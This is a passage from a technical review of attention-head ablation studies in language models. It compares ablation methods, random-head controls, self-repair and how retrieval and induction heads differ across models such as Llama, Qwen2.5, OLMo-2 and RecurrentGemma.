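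The ablation method also changes which heads look important. Li and Janson used as a reference the loss when each component's output is replaced with its output on a matching sentence with different names. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with this reference, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Ranking heads by zeroing them may therefore put heads with large constants near the top, and the ablation curve then mixes their effects with those of retrieval heads.

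The sparsity of a circuit also depends on the ablation method. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes cutting a model down to the components needed for one task. The researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation. Some of the extra components may have been needed only for the constant part of their output, which mean ablation keeps and zero ablation removes.

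Mean and optimal ablation delete only what varies across the reference prompts, so an answer shared by all of them can survive. In Michalak and Abreu's needle test, every prompt contains the same San Francisco sentence. A retrieval head's average output over those prompts could point to "sandwich", and inserting that average would then put part of the answer back. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, trains its replacement vectors for up to 1,000 steps to lower the model's error on the task. If all prompts share an answer, this training can encode it in the vectors. The reference prompts should therefore contain different needles, or none.

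Another option is to replace the head's output with its output on a similar prompt that differs in one detail, as Tan and colleagues did by changing the numbers in their needles. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend changes of this kind because either prompt could occur in normal use. The drawback is that the false number in the head's output adds evidence for a wrong answer, which is a clear case of spoofing.

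### What retrieval studies remove

Retrieval studies use "ablation" for quite different operations:

| Study | What the experimenters changed | What the head could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, main experiments | Set its whole output to zero | Nothing |
| Bick and colleagues, separate Zamba2-7B test | Set its attention at the last token to zero | Process the rest of the prompt |
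| Michalak and Abreu, main version | Set its output to zero while the model answered | Work normally while the model read the prompt |
| *Logit-Contribution Scoring* | Replaced its query with an average one while the model answered | Attend with that query and copy what it found |
| *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* | Set its whole output to zero | Nothing |

The narrower operations can cause fewer side effects. In the Zamba2-7B test, MMLU collapsed while the knowledge score held steady. But the knowledge tests score whole answers, often several words long. If the code zeroed the last row of whatever text it was scoring, it disturbed only one position in each answer, so the knowledge score could hardly have changed.

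*Logit-Contribution Scoring* replaces the head's query with an average from 50 sample prompts, and argues that this keeps later layers within their normal range. This doesn't fully remove the head, because it still compares the average query with the current prompt's keys and passes on the current prompt's values. If the average query matches the needle, some retrieval continues, and the ablation curve will be too gentle.

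### Removing heads while the model reads

Michalak and Abreu also removed heads both while the model read the prompt and while it answered. This made almost no difference in Jamba. RecurrentGemma-2B's score had previously held until only one head per layer was left, but now it dropped to 20% as soon as they removed any heads.

Their explanation is that RecurrentGemma stores the keys and values of the prompt's tokens and reuses them for every word of the answer. Removing a head while the model reads the prompt slightly changes everything that later layers compute from that head's output, and the altered keys and values stay in storage. Jamba ran without this storage, so they expected the ablation to damage it less.

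Another of their experiments doesn't fit this explanation well. When they removed all attention during reading and restored it for the answer, RecurrentGemma-2B scored 68.8%, compared with 50.3% for the intact model, even though removing every head should distort the stored keys and values more than removing a few. The harm may come from removing only some of the heads, or from removing heads in both stages at once, but these results don't separate the two. The 68.8% shows that the model can retrieve without any attention during reading, so the sudden drop to 20% after removing a few heads is weaker evidence than it looks that those heads have no backups.

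Jamba's results may also have a simpler cause. If the model ran without stored keys and values, it probably had to process the whole prompt again for each new word. Removing heads "during the answer" would then have removed them for the prompt as well, making the two versions of the experiment nearly the same. In that case, only the RecurrentGemma results show that recurrent layers fail at retrieval even after attention has worked normally on the prompt.

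The text a model produces can reveal damage that a retrieval score doesn't. In one example, with all attention removed in both stages, RecurrentGemma-2B answered the San Francisco question by repeating "I am a programmer." That answer correctly scores zero, but the repetition shows that the model had lost more than the ability to retrieve the needle.

### When removing more does less harm

Michalak and Abreu tested Jamba on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. It scored 6.6 points below the intact model with all attention heads removed, and 9.1 points below with only the five most focused heads kept in each attention layer. (They report the gap between the two as 2.8 points, but these figures imply 2.5.) On MMLU, as expected, removing all the heads did more damage, lowering the score by about 42 points, compared with about 6 when five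 heads per layer were kept.

Ablation can do more than delete information. A model with 20 heads can do worse than one with none if the remaining heads depend on ones that were removed. Suppose one head writes +5 in some direction and a second writes −5 to cancel it. Removing both leaves the total at zero, while removing only the second leaves an unwanted 5. Michalak and Abreu give a similar explanation, that removing the wrong heads can introduce noise or a misleading flow of information. A gap of under three points may also be partly chance.

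In another experiment, they edited the attention weights of RecurrentGemma-2B without removing heads. They could hide the needle from attention, hide everything else, or set all weights to zero, and they chose the edits for reading and answering separately.

| While the model read | Score with normal attention in the answer | Score with attention only to the needle in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal attention | 50.3% | 85.7% |
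| Needle hidden | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Only the needle visible | 70.6% | 18.2% |
| No attention | 68.8% | 17.0% |

The rise from 50.3% to 85.7% is not very surprising, because blocking attention to everything but the needle showed the model where the answer was. The other numbers in the left column are harder to explain, because all three of these edits to the reading stage improved the score even though the model didn't get that help while answering. (A fourth edit, which left only the needle visible but weighted all its tokens equally, lowered the score to zero and made the model write mostly nonsense.) Attention during reading apparently interfered with this test more than it helped. An ablated score therefore reflects both the useful work the model lost and any interference the ablation removed, so the score may drop only slightly even when much of that work is lost.

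The table also shows redundancy between two stages of processing, rather than between two heads. Removing attention during reading raised the score by 18.5 points, and restricting attention during the answer raised it by 35.4. Doing both lowered it by 33.3. The pair test gives $I = 0.333 + 0.185 + 0.354 = +0.87$, a strong sign that either stage can make up for the other. Michalak and Abreu likewise conclude that the model must see the needle while it answers but can pick up the surrounding context in either stage.

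### Llama's rising perplexity

In their head-removal experiments, Bick and colleagues included one test that measures prediction directly, LAMBADA. The model has to predict the last word of a passage, and the passages are chosen so that people can guess this word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. The score is perplexity, and a value of 4 means that the model gives the right word a probability of about one in four on average.

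| Model | 0 heads removed | 10 | 20 | 30 | Change in knowledge score at the last removal shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10.1 | −2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 7.3 | −4.1 |
| Llamba-3B | 3.6 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 9.1 | −1.2 |
| Llamba-8B | 4.1 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 7.4 | −0.9 |
| Zamba2-2.7B | 4.2 | 12.8 | 22.2 | – | −4.2 |
| Zamba2-7B | 3.1 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.0 | −3.3 |

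In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 heads doubled the perplexity, so the typical probability of the right word fell from 29% to 15%. The knowledge score fell only from 68.5 to 64.8.

One explanation is that the model lost its ability to use context. LAMBADA requires information from earlier in the passage, which retrieval heads supply, while the knowledge questions are short. The timing supports this explanation, since Llama's perplexity rose most between 10 and 20 removals, the same step at which its MMLU score collapsed, and both changed little after that.

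The other explanation is general damage, and the steady knowledge score is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The knowledge tests only measure which answer the model rates most probable. If an ablation halved the probability of every answer, the model would choose the same ones as before, but its perplexity would double. Removing 20 heads also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on one of the knowledge tests, ARC-Challenge in its ordinary format, from 54.9% to 47.3%, a loss of a quarter of its margin over guessing. In a chat version of the same questions, the score fell from 84.3% to 49.3%. Bick and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the greater need for retrieval in the chat format. That is plausible, but the loss in the ordinary format still needs an explanation.

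In Llama-3.1-8B, loss of the ability to use context probably explains most of the rise, given how closely the rise follows MMLU. A good test would be to remove random heads and measure LAMBADA again. Another would be to compare words that occurred earlier in the passage with words that didn't, since general damage should make both harder to predict.

The LAMBADA results also weaken the contrast between architectures. Removing the first ten heads raised perplexity by 53% in Llamba-8B, a state-space model, compared with 22% in Llama-3.1-8B. The claim that Llamba-8B keeps over 95% of its performance covers the retrieval and knowledge tests but not LAMBADA.

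### Random heads from the same layers

To separate the loss of retrieval from general damage, experimenters most often also remove random heads. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, which matches them by layer, defines the effect of a set of heads $S$ as

$$E(S) = \bar r - t$$

where $t$ is the score without those heads and $\bar r$ is the average score over three random removals. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes audio and video as well as text, removing the retrieval heads (the top 5% of all heads in the study's ranking) lowered the recall of a spoken number from 98.3% to zero. After the random removals the model still scored 96.9%, so $E$ is 96.9 points.

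This control rules out the explanation that any model would fail after losing that many heads at those depths. Matching by layer matters because a disturbance in an early layer passes through more of the network than one near the end. The study also used different examples to choose the heads and to test the ablation, so chance in the selection can't produce the effect.

Small values of $E$ are less reliable. When the study removed heads selected for finding natural images from the model SALMONN Pro 4B, $E$ was −5.2 points on a counting test, which means that removing random heads did more harm than removing the selected ones. The subtraction also assumes that both removals cause the same general damage, which is doubtful when the selected heads differ from the random ones in more than their function.

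Retrieval heads and randomly chosen heads may well differ in the size of their outputs. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors. If a head puts all its attention on one token whose value vector has a length of 1, the output also has a length of 1. If it spreads its attention evenly over 100 such tokens whose value vectors point in unrelated directions, the vectors largely cancel and the output has a length of only about 0.1. Retrieval heads are focused by definition, while a random set probably includes many diffuse heads. Removing retrieval heads could therefore take far more out of the residual stream than removing the same number of random heads.

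The size of the removed output matters because normalisation usually amplifies the rest of the stream more when a larger output is removed. This amplification also contributes to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measured the effect for one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most. The final normalisation amplified the rest of the stream on 91% of those tokens after resampling, 99% after mean ablation and all of them after zeroing. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct token's score even though that head had been adding to it. Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation at its original strength.

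A better control would remove random heads whose outputs are similar in size to those of the retrieval heads, or subtract a random vector of the same length as the one the retrieval heads wrote. *Logit-Contribution Scoring* comes close by removing the lowest-ranked heads, which does no harm. According to the paper, these heads' direct contributions to the answer's score are as large as those of the top heads. The control therefore matches the heads on the size of their direct contributions, but not on the total size of their outputs.

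The image heads in the multimodal study are another useful comparison, because they are also good at finding things in the input. The study compared them with an equally large set of heads that find both spoken and displayed numbers. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, removing the number-finding heads from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lowered the score by 22.3 points more than removing random heads did. Removing the image heads lowered it by 2.5 points more than removing random heads did. The larger drop is therefore unlikely to be a general effect of removing focused heads.

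### Unrelated tasks

A random control compares different heads on the same task. An experimenter can also remove the same heads and test a different task. *Logit-Contribution Scoring* combines the two results in its dissociation score:

$$DS(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}$$

$R_0$ and $R(k)$ are the retrieval scores before and after removing $k$ heads. $P_0$ and $P(k)$ are the corresponding average accuracies on questions that the model can answer without a source text. These are questions about which country a city belongs to, 100 popular trivia questions, and sums such as 47 + 23. If retrieval falls from 0.40 to zero and accuracy on these questions falls from 90% to 81%, the score is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$.

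A high score means that the removal didn't simply break the model. It also rules out output size as the explanation, since removing a large vector should disturb the sums as well. The heads that this paper selected had the highest peak score in all six models tested, and accuracy on the other questions stayed close to its original level.

But a high score doesn't rule out damage that shows up only in long prompts or on hard questions. The other tasks are short and easy, so a model could lose some of its ability and still get them right. Putting the same trivia questions at the end of a long irrelevant text would make the comparison fairer. A middling score, such as 0.5, is also ambiguous. The removal could have halved retrieval and harmed nothing else, or destroyed retrieval and half of everything else.

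An unrelated task is less useful as a control if it also requires retrieval. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how a model's earlier answers steer its later ones, replaces one direction in the residual stream with its average value and checks for side effects on ordinary text and on MMLU. MMLU would be a poor control for ablating retrieval heads, because the model has to find the right letter in the prompt. Perplexity on ordinary text is more suitable, but it also depends partly on copying words from earlier in the passage.

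### Restoring the removed signal

The most direct check is to put back part of what the ablation removed. Comparing zero and mean ablation does this, since mean ablation is the same as zeroing a head and then restoring its constant. In the example with outputs of 9 and 14, restoring the constant recovers 8.4 of the 10 units lost. If retrieval returns with the constant alone, it didn't need the head's information about the prompt, whereas if retrieval stays at zero, the missing constant can't be the reason.

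An experimenter can then restore only the part of the output that differs between one needle and another. If this brings back the right answer, the layers that read the signal must still work, and the loss came from the missing information. Bick and colleagues grafted a Llama head into a state-space model, and the resulting gain is related evidence because ablation damage can't explain it.

A failed restoration is harder to interpret, as Zhang and Nanda found on GPT-2's names task. They disturbed the repeated name in the sentence, either by swapping it for the other name or by adding random noise to its vector. Then they restored the original outputs of a few heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name. This brought back 104% of the right name's normal lead after the swap, but only 49% after the noise.

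The restored heads carried the same information in both cases, so missing information from those heads can't explain the difference. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise also disrupted the attention of the later heads that copy the name. In the intact model, those later heads put an average of 58% of their attention on the right name. With the noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other, and the restoration didn't bring back the normal pattern. If restoring a retrieval head fails to bring back the answer, the ablation may have damaged the heads that read its output.

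## How results differ between models and tasks

The same ablation can stop retrieval entirely in one model and only partly in another. Bayram removed all the retrieval heads found in OLMo-2-7B and in Qwen2.5-7B, two transformers of similar size. Both models found every needle when intact, and also when they lost the same number of random heads instead. OLMo-2 found no needles without its 87 retrieval heads, while Qwen2.5 still found 58% of them after losing its 58 retrieval heads.

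Each model answered 150 prompts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens and had to reproduce a five-character code exactly. The sampling error for Qwen2.5 is about four points, so chance does not explain the gap, but the models may still differ only in degree. If characters fail independently, Qwen2.5's 58% exact recall means that it got about 90% of the characters right, and a model that got 40% right would fail to reproduce any of the 150 codes exactly about one time in five.

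### Possible reasons for the gap

The number of heads removed explains little, since the shares were similar: 87 of OLMo-2's 1,024 heads (8.5%) and 58 of Qwen2.5's 784 (7.4%). The choice of heads may explain more, because Bayram chose them with a quick test that checks where each head attends just before the answer begins. A stricter test checks where heads attend while the model processes the answer. According to the published overlap figures, the two tests agree on about 64% of the heads in OLMo-2 but only 36% in Qwen2.5, so the ablation may have left many of Qwen2.5's copying heads in place.

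Whether Qwen2.5 or OLMo-2 is damaged more depends on the ablation. When Bayram zeroed the 16 slowest-rotating dimensions in only the top 30 heads of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to between 28% and 34% across three runs, lower than after removing all 58 heads. In OLMo-2, the same partial ablation left accuracy at 88.5%, compared with 0% after full removal. The altered heads in Qwen2.5 kept writing to the residual stream, probably from the wrong tokens, which may have done more harm than writing nothing.

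Prompt length could also contribute to that reversal. The partial damage was measured at 4,096 tokens, but the 58% is an average over three lengths. Qwen2.5 would average 58% if, for example, it found every needle at 1,024 tokens, 60% at 2,048 and 14% at 4,096. Length can't directly explain the gap between the models, because both were tested at the same three lengths, but the gap might shrink on longer prompts. With the same 30 heads altered, the damage to Qwen2.5 grew from 72 points at 4,096 tokens to 78 at 8,192.

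The models also differ in whether their heads share keys and values. In OLMo-2, each head has its own. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share one set, a design called grouped-query attention. The 58 retrieval heads belong to 27 of these groups, and only one group consists entirely of retrieval heads. In the other 26, the heads that were not ablated could still read the same keys and values as the ablated ones. These heads are plausible backups, though they would need suitable queries of their own to find the needle.

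However, sharing keys and values doesn't guarantee that other heads can compensate for the ones removed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also uses grouped-query attention, and it failed the needle test almost completely when Zhang and colleagues removed 32 heads. Removing whole groups from Qwen2.5 would better test whether heads in the same group compensate for each other.

The number of heads that attend to the needle also doesn't predict which model can still retrieve it after ablation. Most heads in OLMo-2 show some retrieval signal, while 86% of heads in Qwen2.5 have a retrieval score of exactly zero. OLMo-2 was the model whose retrieval collapsed, even though it had more heads that could have served as backups. The two models also differ in training data and tokenizer, so this comparison can't isolate a cause.

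### Induction in three small models

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, compared models on induction, a simpler form of copying. Each of 2,000 test sequences contained a random token A followed by a random token B, then filler, then A again, and the model had to predict B. Xu scored each head by its selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to B}}{1/(T-1)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, so the score is the head's attention to B divided by an even share, $1/T$. In a sequence of 256 tokens, a head that gives B 20% of its attention scores about 51.

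Xu removed every head above a selectivity threshold, then lowered the threshold, rather than removing a fixed number of heads at each step. If accuracy stays flat as the threshold falls, it can mean that the additional heads don't matter or that no heads were added. In OLMoE, for example, thresholds of 50 and 30 select the same four heads. The table converts the published accuracies into numbers of correct answers.

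| Heads removed | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 correct | 96 correct | 81 correct |
| Selectivity of 100 or more | 2 heads: 1 correct | 3 heads: about 1 correct | – |
| 50 or more | 3 heads: 1 correct | 4 heads: 0 correct | 3 heads: 5 correct |
| 30 or more | 1 correct | 4 heads: 0 correct | 6 heads: 1 correct |
| 10 or more | 1 correct | 0 correct | 11 heads: 0 correct |

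Xu's results are better evidence that the induction circuits in OLMo, OLMoE, and Pythia are similarly sparse than that their sizes differ. In all three models, removing the two or three most selective heads eliminated about 94% or more of the correct answers. Xu concludes that two heads carry induction in OLMo, four in OLMoE, and six or more in Pythia, but the Pythia results for three heads and six differ by four sequences out of 2,000.

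These results are weak evidence about backup heads, because the intact models were right only 1% to 5% of the time. With accuracy that low, a modest loss of evidence could eliminate nearly all the correct answers even if other heads still supplied some of the evidence. Removing random heads from the same layers of Pythia raised accuracy from 4% to 36% in one trial, and accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3% in eight others. Xu could not find a consistent explanation. The model can evidently do induction much better than its normal score suggests, so something else in the network must be lowering its accuracy.

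### Six training runs of one model

Training the same model again can change which heads it needs. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on simple stories six times, using the same architecture and data but different random seeds. Some training texts contained a secret code that the model had to repeat later. In each run, the model learned to do this with a different set of heads.

In one run, removing four heads from the first layer lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four others from that layer did not lower it. Removing each of the first four on its own lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 points. These losses add up to 36.6 points, about half of the 69.2 points lost when all four were removed together, which suggests that the remaining heads can partly compensate when one is removed.

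The last two layers contributed almost nothing in that run, since accuracy was still 82.6% after all 32 of their heads were removed. In another run, removing just four heads from those layers lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. Removing instead the four first-layer heads that mattered in the other run lowered it to 25.1%. Xu infers that the second model uses both sets of heads. But the random control for this run covered only the last two layers, so general damage to the model could account for some of the loss from removing the first-layer heads.

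Architecture, data and task therefore don't determine how a model retrieves, at least at this size. Nobody has repeated the comparison on the models discussed here that have seven billion parameters or more, so the gap between OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 might be partly due to chance differences between training runs.

### Company filings and fragile tasks

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026), Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested whether three models with seven to eight billion parameters have separate retrieval heads for each task or one pool that serves many. They built eight fact-extraction tasks from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies submit to the securities regulator. For each task, they ranked heads by how they attend from the question to the text, removed the top heads, and scored the model on all eight tasks.

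Within each model, heads selected on one task also mattered for the others, which suggests that the tasks share a pool of heads. Results matched less well between models. Anand and colleagues compared the damage from removing each task's head group in one model with the damage from removing the corresponding group in another. After they allowed for the number of heads removed, one model's results predicted only 2% to 15% of the variation in the other's ($R^2$ = 0.02 to 0.15). The tasks that collapsed were more consistent between models, with an $R^2$ of 0.18 to 0.59.

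These figures don't compare individual heads, because head 5 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. If each correlation is based on eight tasks, an $R^2$ below about 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so only the upper end of the range for tasks would be firm evidence that models share weak points.

Anand and colleagues also restored the removed heads' original outputs. The correct answer then regained a substantial part, and sometimes nearly all, of its lost log-probability. Restoring random heads, low-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not have this effect, so general damage is unlikely to explain most of the loss.

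Different models may fail on the same tasks after ablation because those tasks require more evidence. As with the ten additive heads, a demanding task would fail after fewer removals than an easy one, whichever heads the experimenter removes, so even two models with entirely different heads would fail on the same tasks. That agreement wouldn't show whether any head can replace another. Comparing the correct answer's lead on each task in the intact models would show whether the fragile tasks are the ones with smaller leads.

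### How far damage spreads between tasks

The filing tasks resemble one another, which may be why damage spread so widely. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compared heads' retrieval scores across more varied tasks, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional. For most real tasks, the scores had a similarity above 0.66 with those for artificial versions of the same task. The scores for question answering were much less similar to those for finding the documents that support a summary. The paper suggests that different tasks use different subsets of retrieval heads.

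The heads a model uses for retrieval seem to depend more on the kind of target than on the form in which it appears. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* reports that largely the same heads retrieve a string of digits from audio and from visual input, while other kinds of target involve partly different heads. An experimenter who selects heads using one kind of target could therefore miss some that matter for another. If the model can still do the second task after the selected heads are ablated, those missed heads could be mistaken for backups.

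Some heads affect one kind of task almost exclusively. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed up to five heads selected for mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the first lowered the GSM8K score from 78.5 to 50.4 without affecting other tasks. Removing all five lowered it to 30.1, while the other tasks lost 1.1 points on average. These heads may do something other than retrieval, but the result shows that a low GSM8K score after an ablation doesn't have to come from damage to retrieval heads that many tasks share.

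Models also differ in how well they tolerate the removal of any attention heads. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) removed 8 to 64 heads with particular roles in logic problems, including heads that retrieve facts from the prompt. In Qwen3, this did much more harm than removing random heads. In Mistral, removing either kind did severe harm, so a steep drop in performance would be poor evidence of a specialised circuit there. In Llama 3.1, removing more than eight heads did little further harm, and the study could not clearly separate the heads' roles.

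Removing heads can also hurt different tasks in different models. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studied heads that help a model recognise a task from examples in the prompt. The researchers selected the top 3% of heads on a sentiment test, then removed them and tested the models on six other tasks. In three Llama models, accuracy fell to nearly zero on three of the six, including another sentiment test, MR. Yi-34B lost accuracy on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rather than on MR. Two Qwen models showed a similar pattern to Llama, with smaller losses.

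These tests offer only two or three possible labels, so guessing would score well above the near-zero accuracy seen here. The models had probably stopped answering with a valid label, so the scores don't show whether they could still tell right labels from wrong ones.

### The same questions in two formats

Bick and colleagues tested the same model, with the same heads removed, on the same school science questions from ARC-Challenge, and changed only the format. The ordinary format, which is one of the six knowledge tests, compares the probabilities of full answers. In the chat format, the model had to write a reply, which they scored by exact match.

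| Model | Heads removed | Ordinary format | Chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 45.5% | 76.8% |
| | 10 | 43.6% | 72.2% |
| | 20 | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| | 30 | 41.9% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 54.9% | 84.3% |
| | 10 | 51.6% | 77.1% |
| | 20 | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| | 30 | 47.9% | 53.6% |

The intact Llama-3.1-8B did 29.4 points better in the chat format, and removing 20 heads reduced that advantage to 2 points. In the 3B model, removing 30 heads reduced the advantage from 31.3 points to 1.3. The heads mainly supported whatever made the chat format easier.

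Bick and colleagues attribute this to retrieval, because chat spreads the relevant content over several turns. They also note that the chat format lets the model reason before it answers. Wu and colleagues found that written-out reasoning also depends on retrieval heads, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations. It also doesn't include random removals, so we can't tell how much of the loss in chat comes from general difficulty in writing a reply that matches the expected answer.

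The gentle curve in the ordinary format could mean that other heads replaced the missing ones, or that scoring a full answer hardly needed those heads. A task that doesn't depend on a head can't show whether that head has a backup. The same caution applies to the contrast between MMLU and SWDE in Llama.

Masking retrieval heads can harm performance less on a task that looks like pure retrieval than on one that doesn't. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) masked these heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the model in several languages. On MLQA, where the answer is a phrase from a supplied passage, the average score fell from 41.8 to 32.4. On MMLU-ProX, a set of difficult exam questions, it fell from 29.3 to 7.0. Most of these questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10. Because the masked model scored lower than that, it must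 often have failed to give a valid answer.

### Untested models

Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A few ablations used models with up to about 30 billion, and Wu and colleagues included Mixtral, which has about 47 billion, but none of the head-removal curves covers a model with hundreds of billions. Results from smaller models may not hold at that size. Gupta and colleagues found that self-repair weakened as Pythia models grew, but the largest had only 12 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't run ablations on models whose weights are private, because ablation requires access to internal activations.

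Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward layers for each token, are also underrepresented. OLMoE and Mixtral are the only two here with ablation curves, and the OLMoE curve measures induction on random tokens.

Evidence on long prompts is also limited. Bayram stopped at 4,096 tokens when removing whole heads, although some of the models in the study accept 128,000. Wu and colleagues went up to 100,000 tokens, but on older models. Nobody has yet removed the same heads from several recent models across that whole range of lengths. Doing so would show whether a backup that works on a short prompt still works on a long one.
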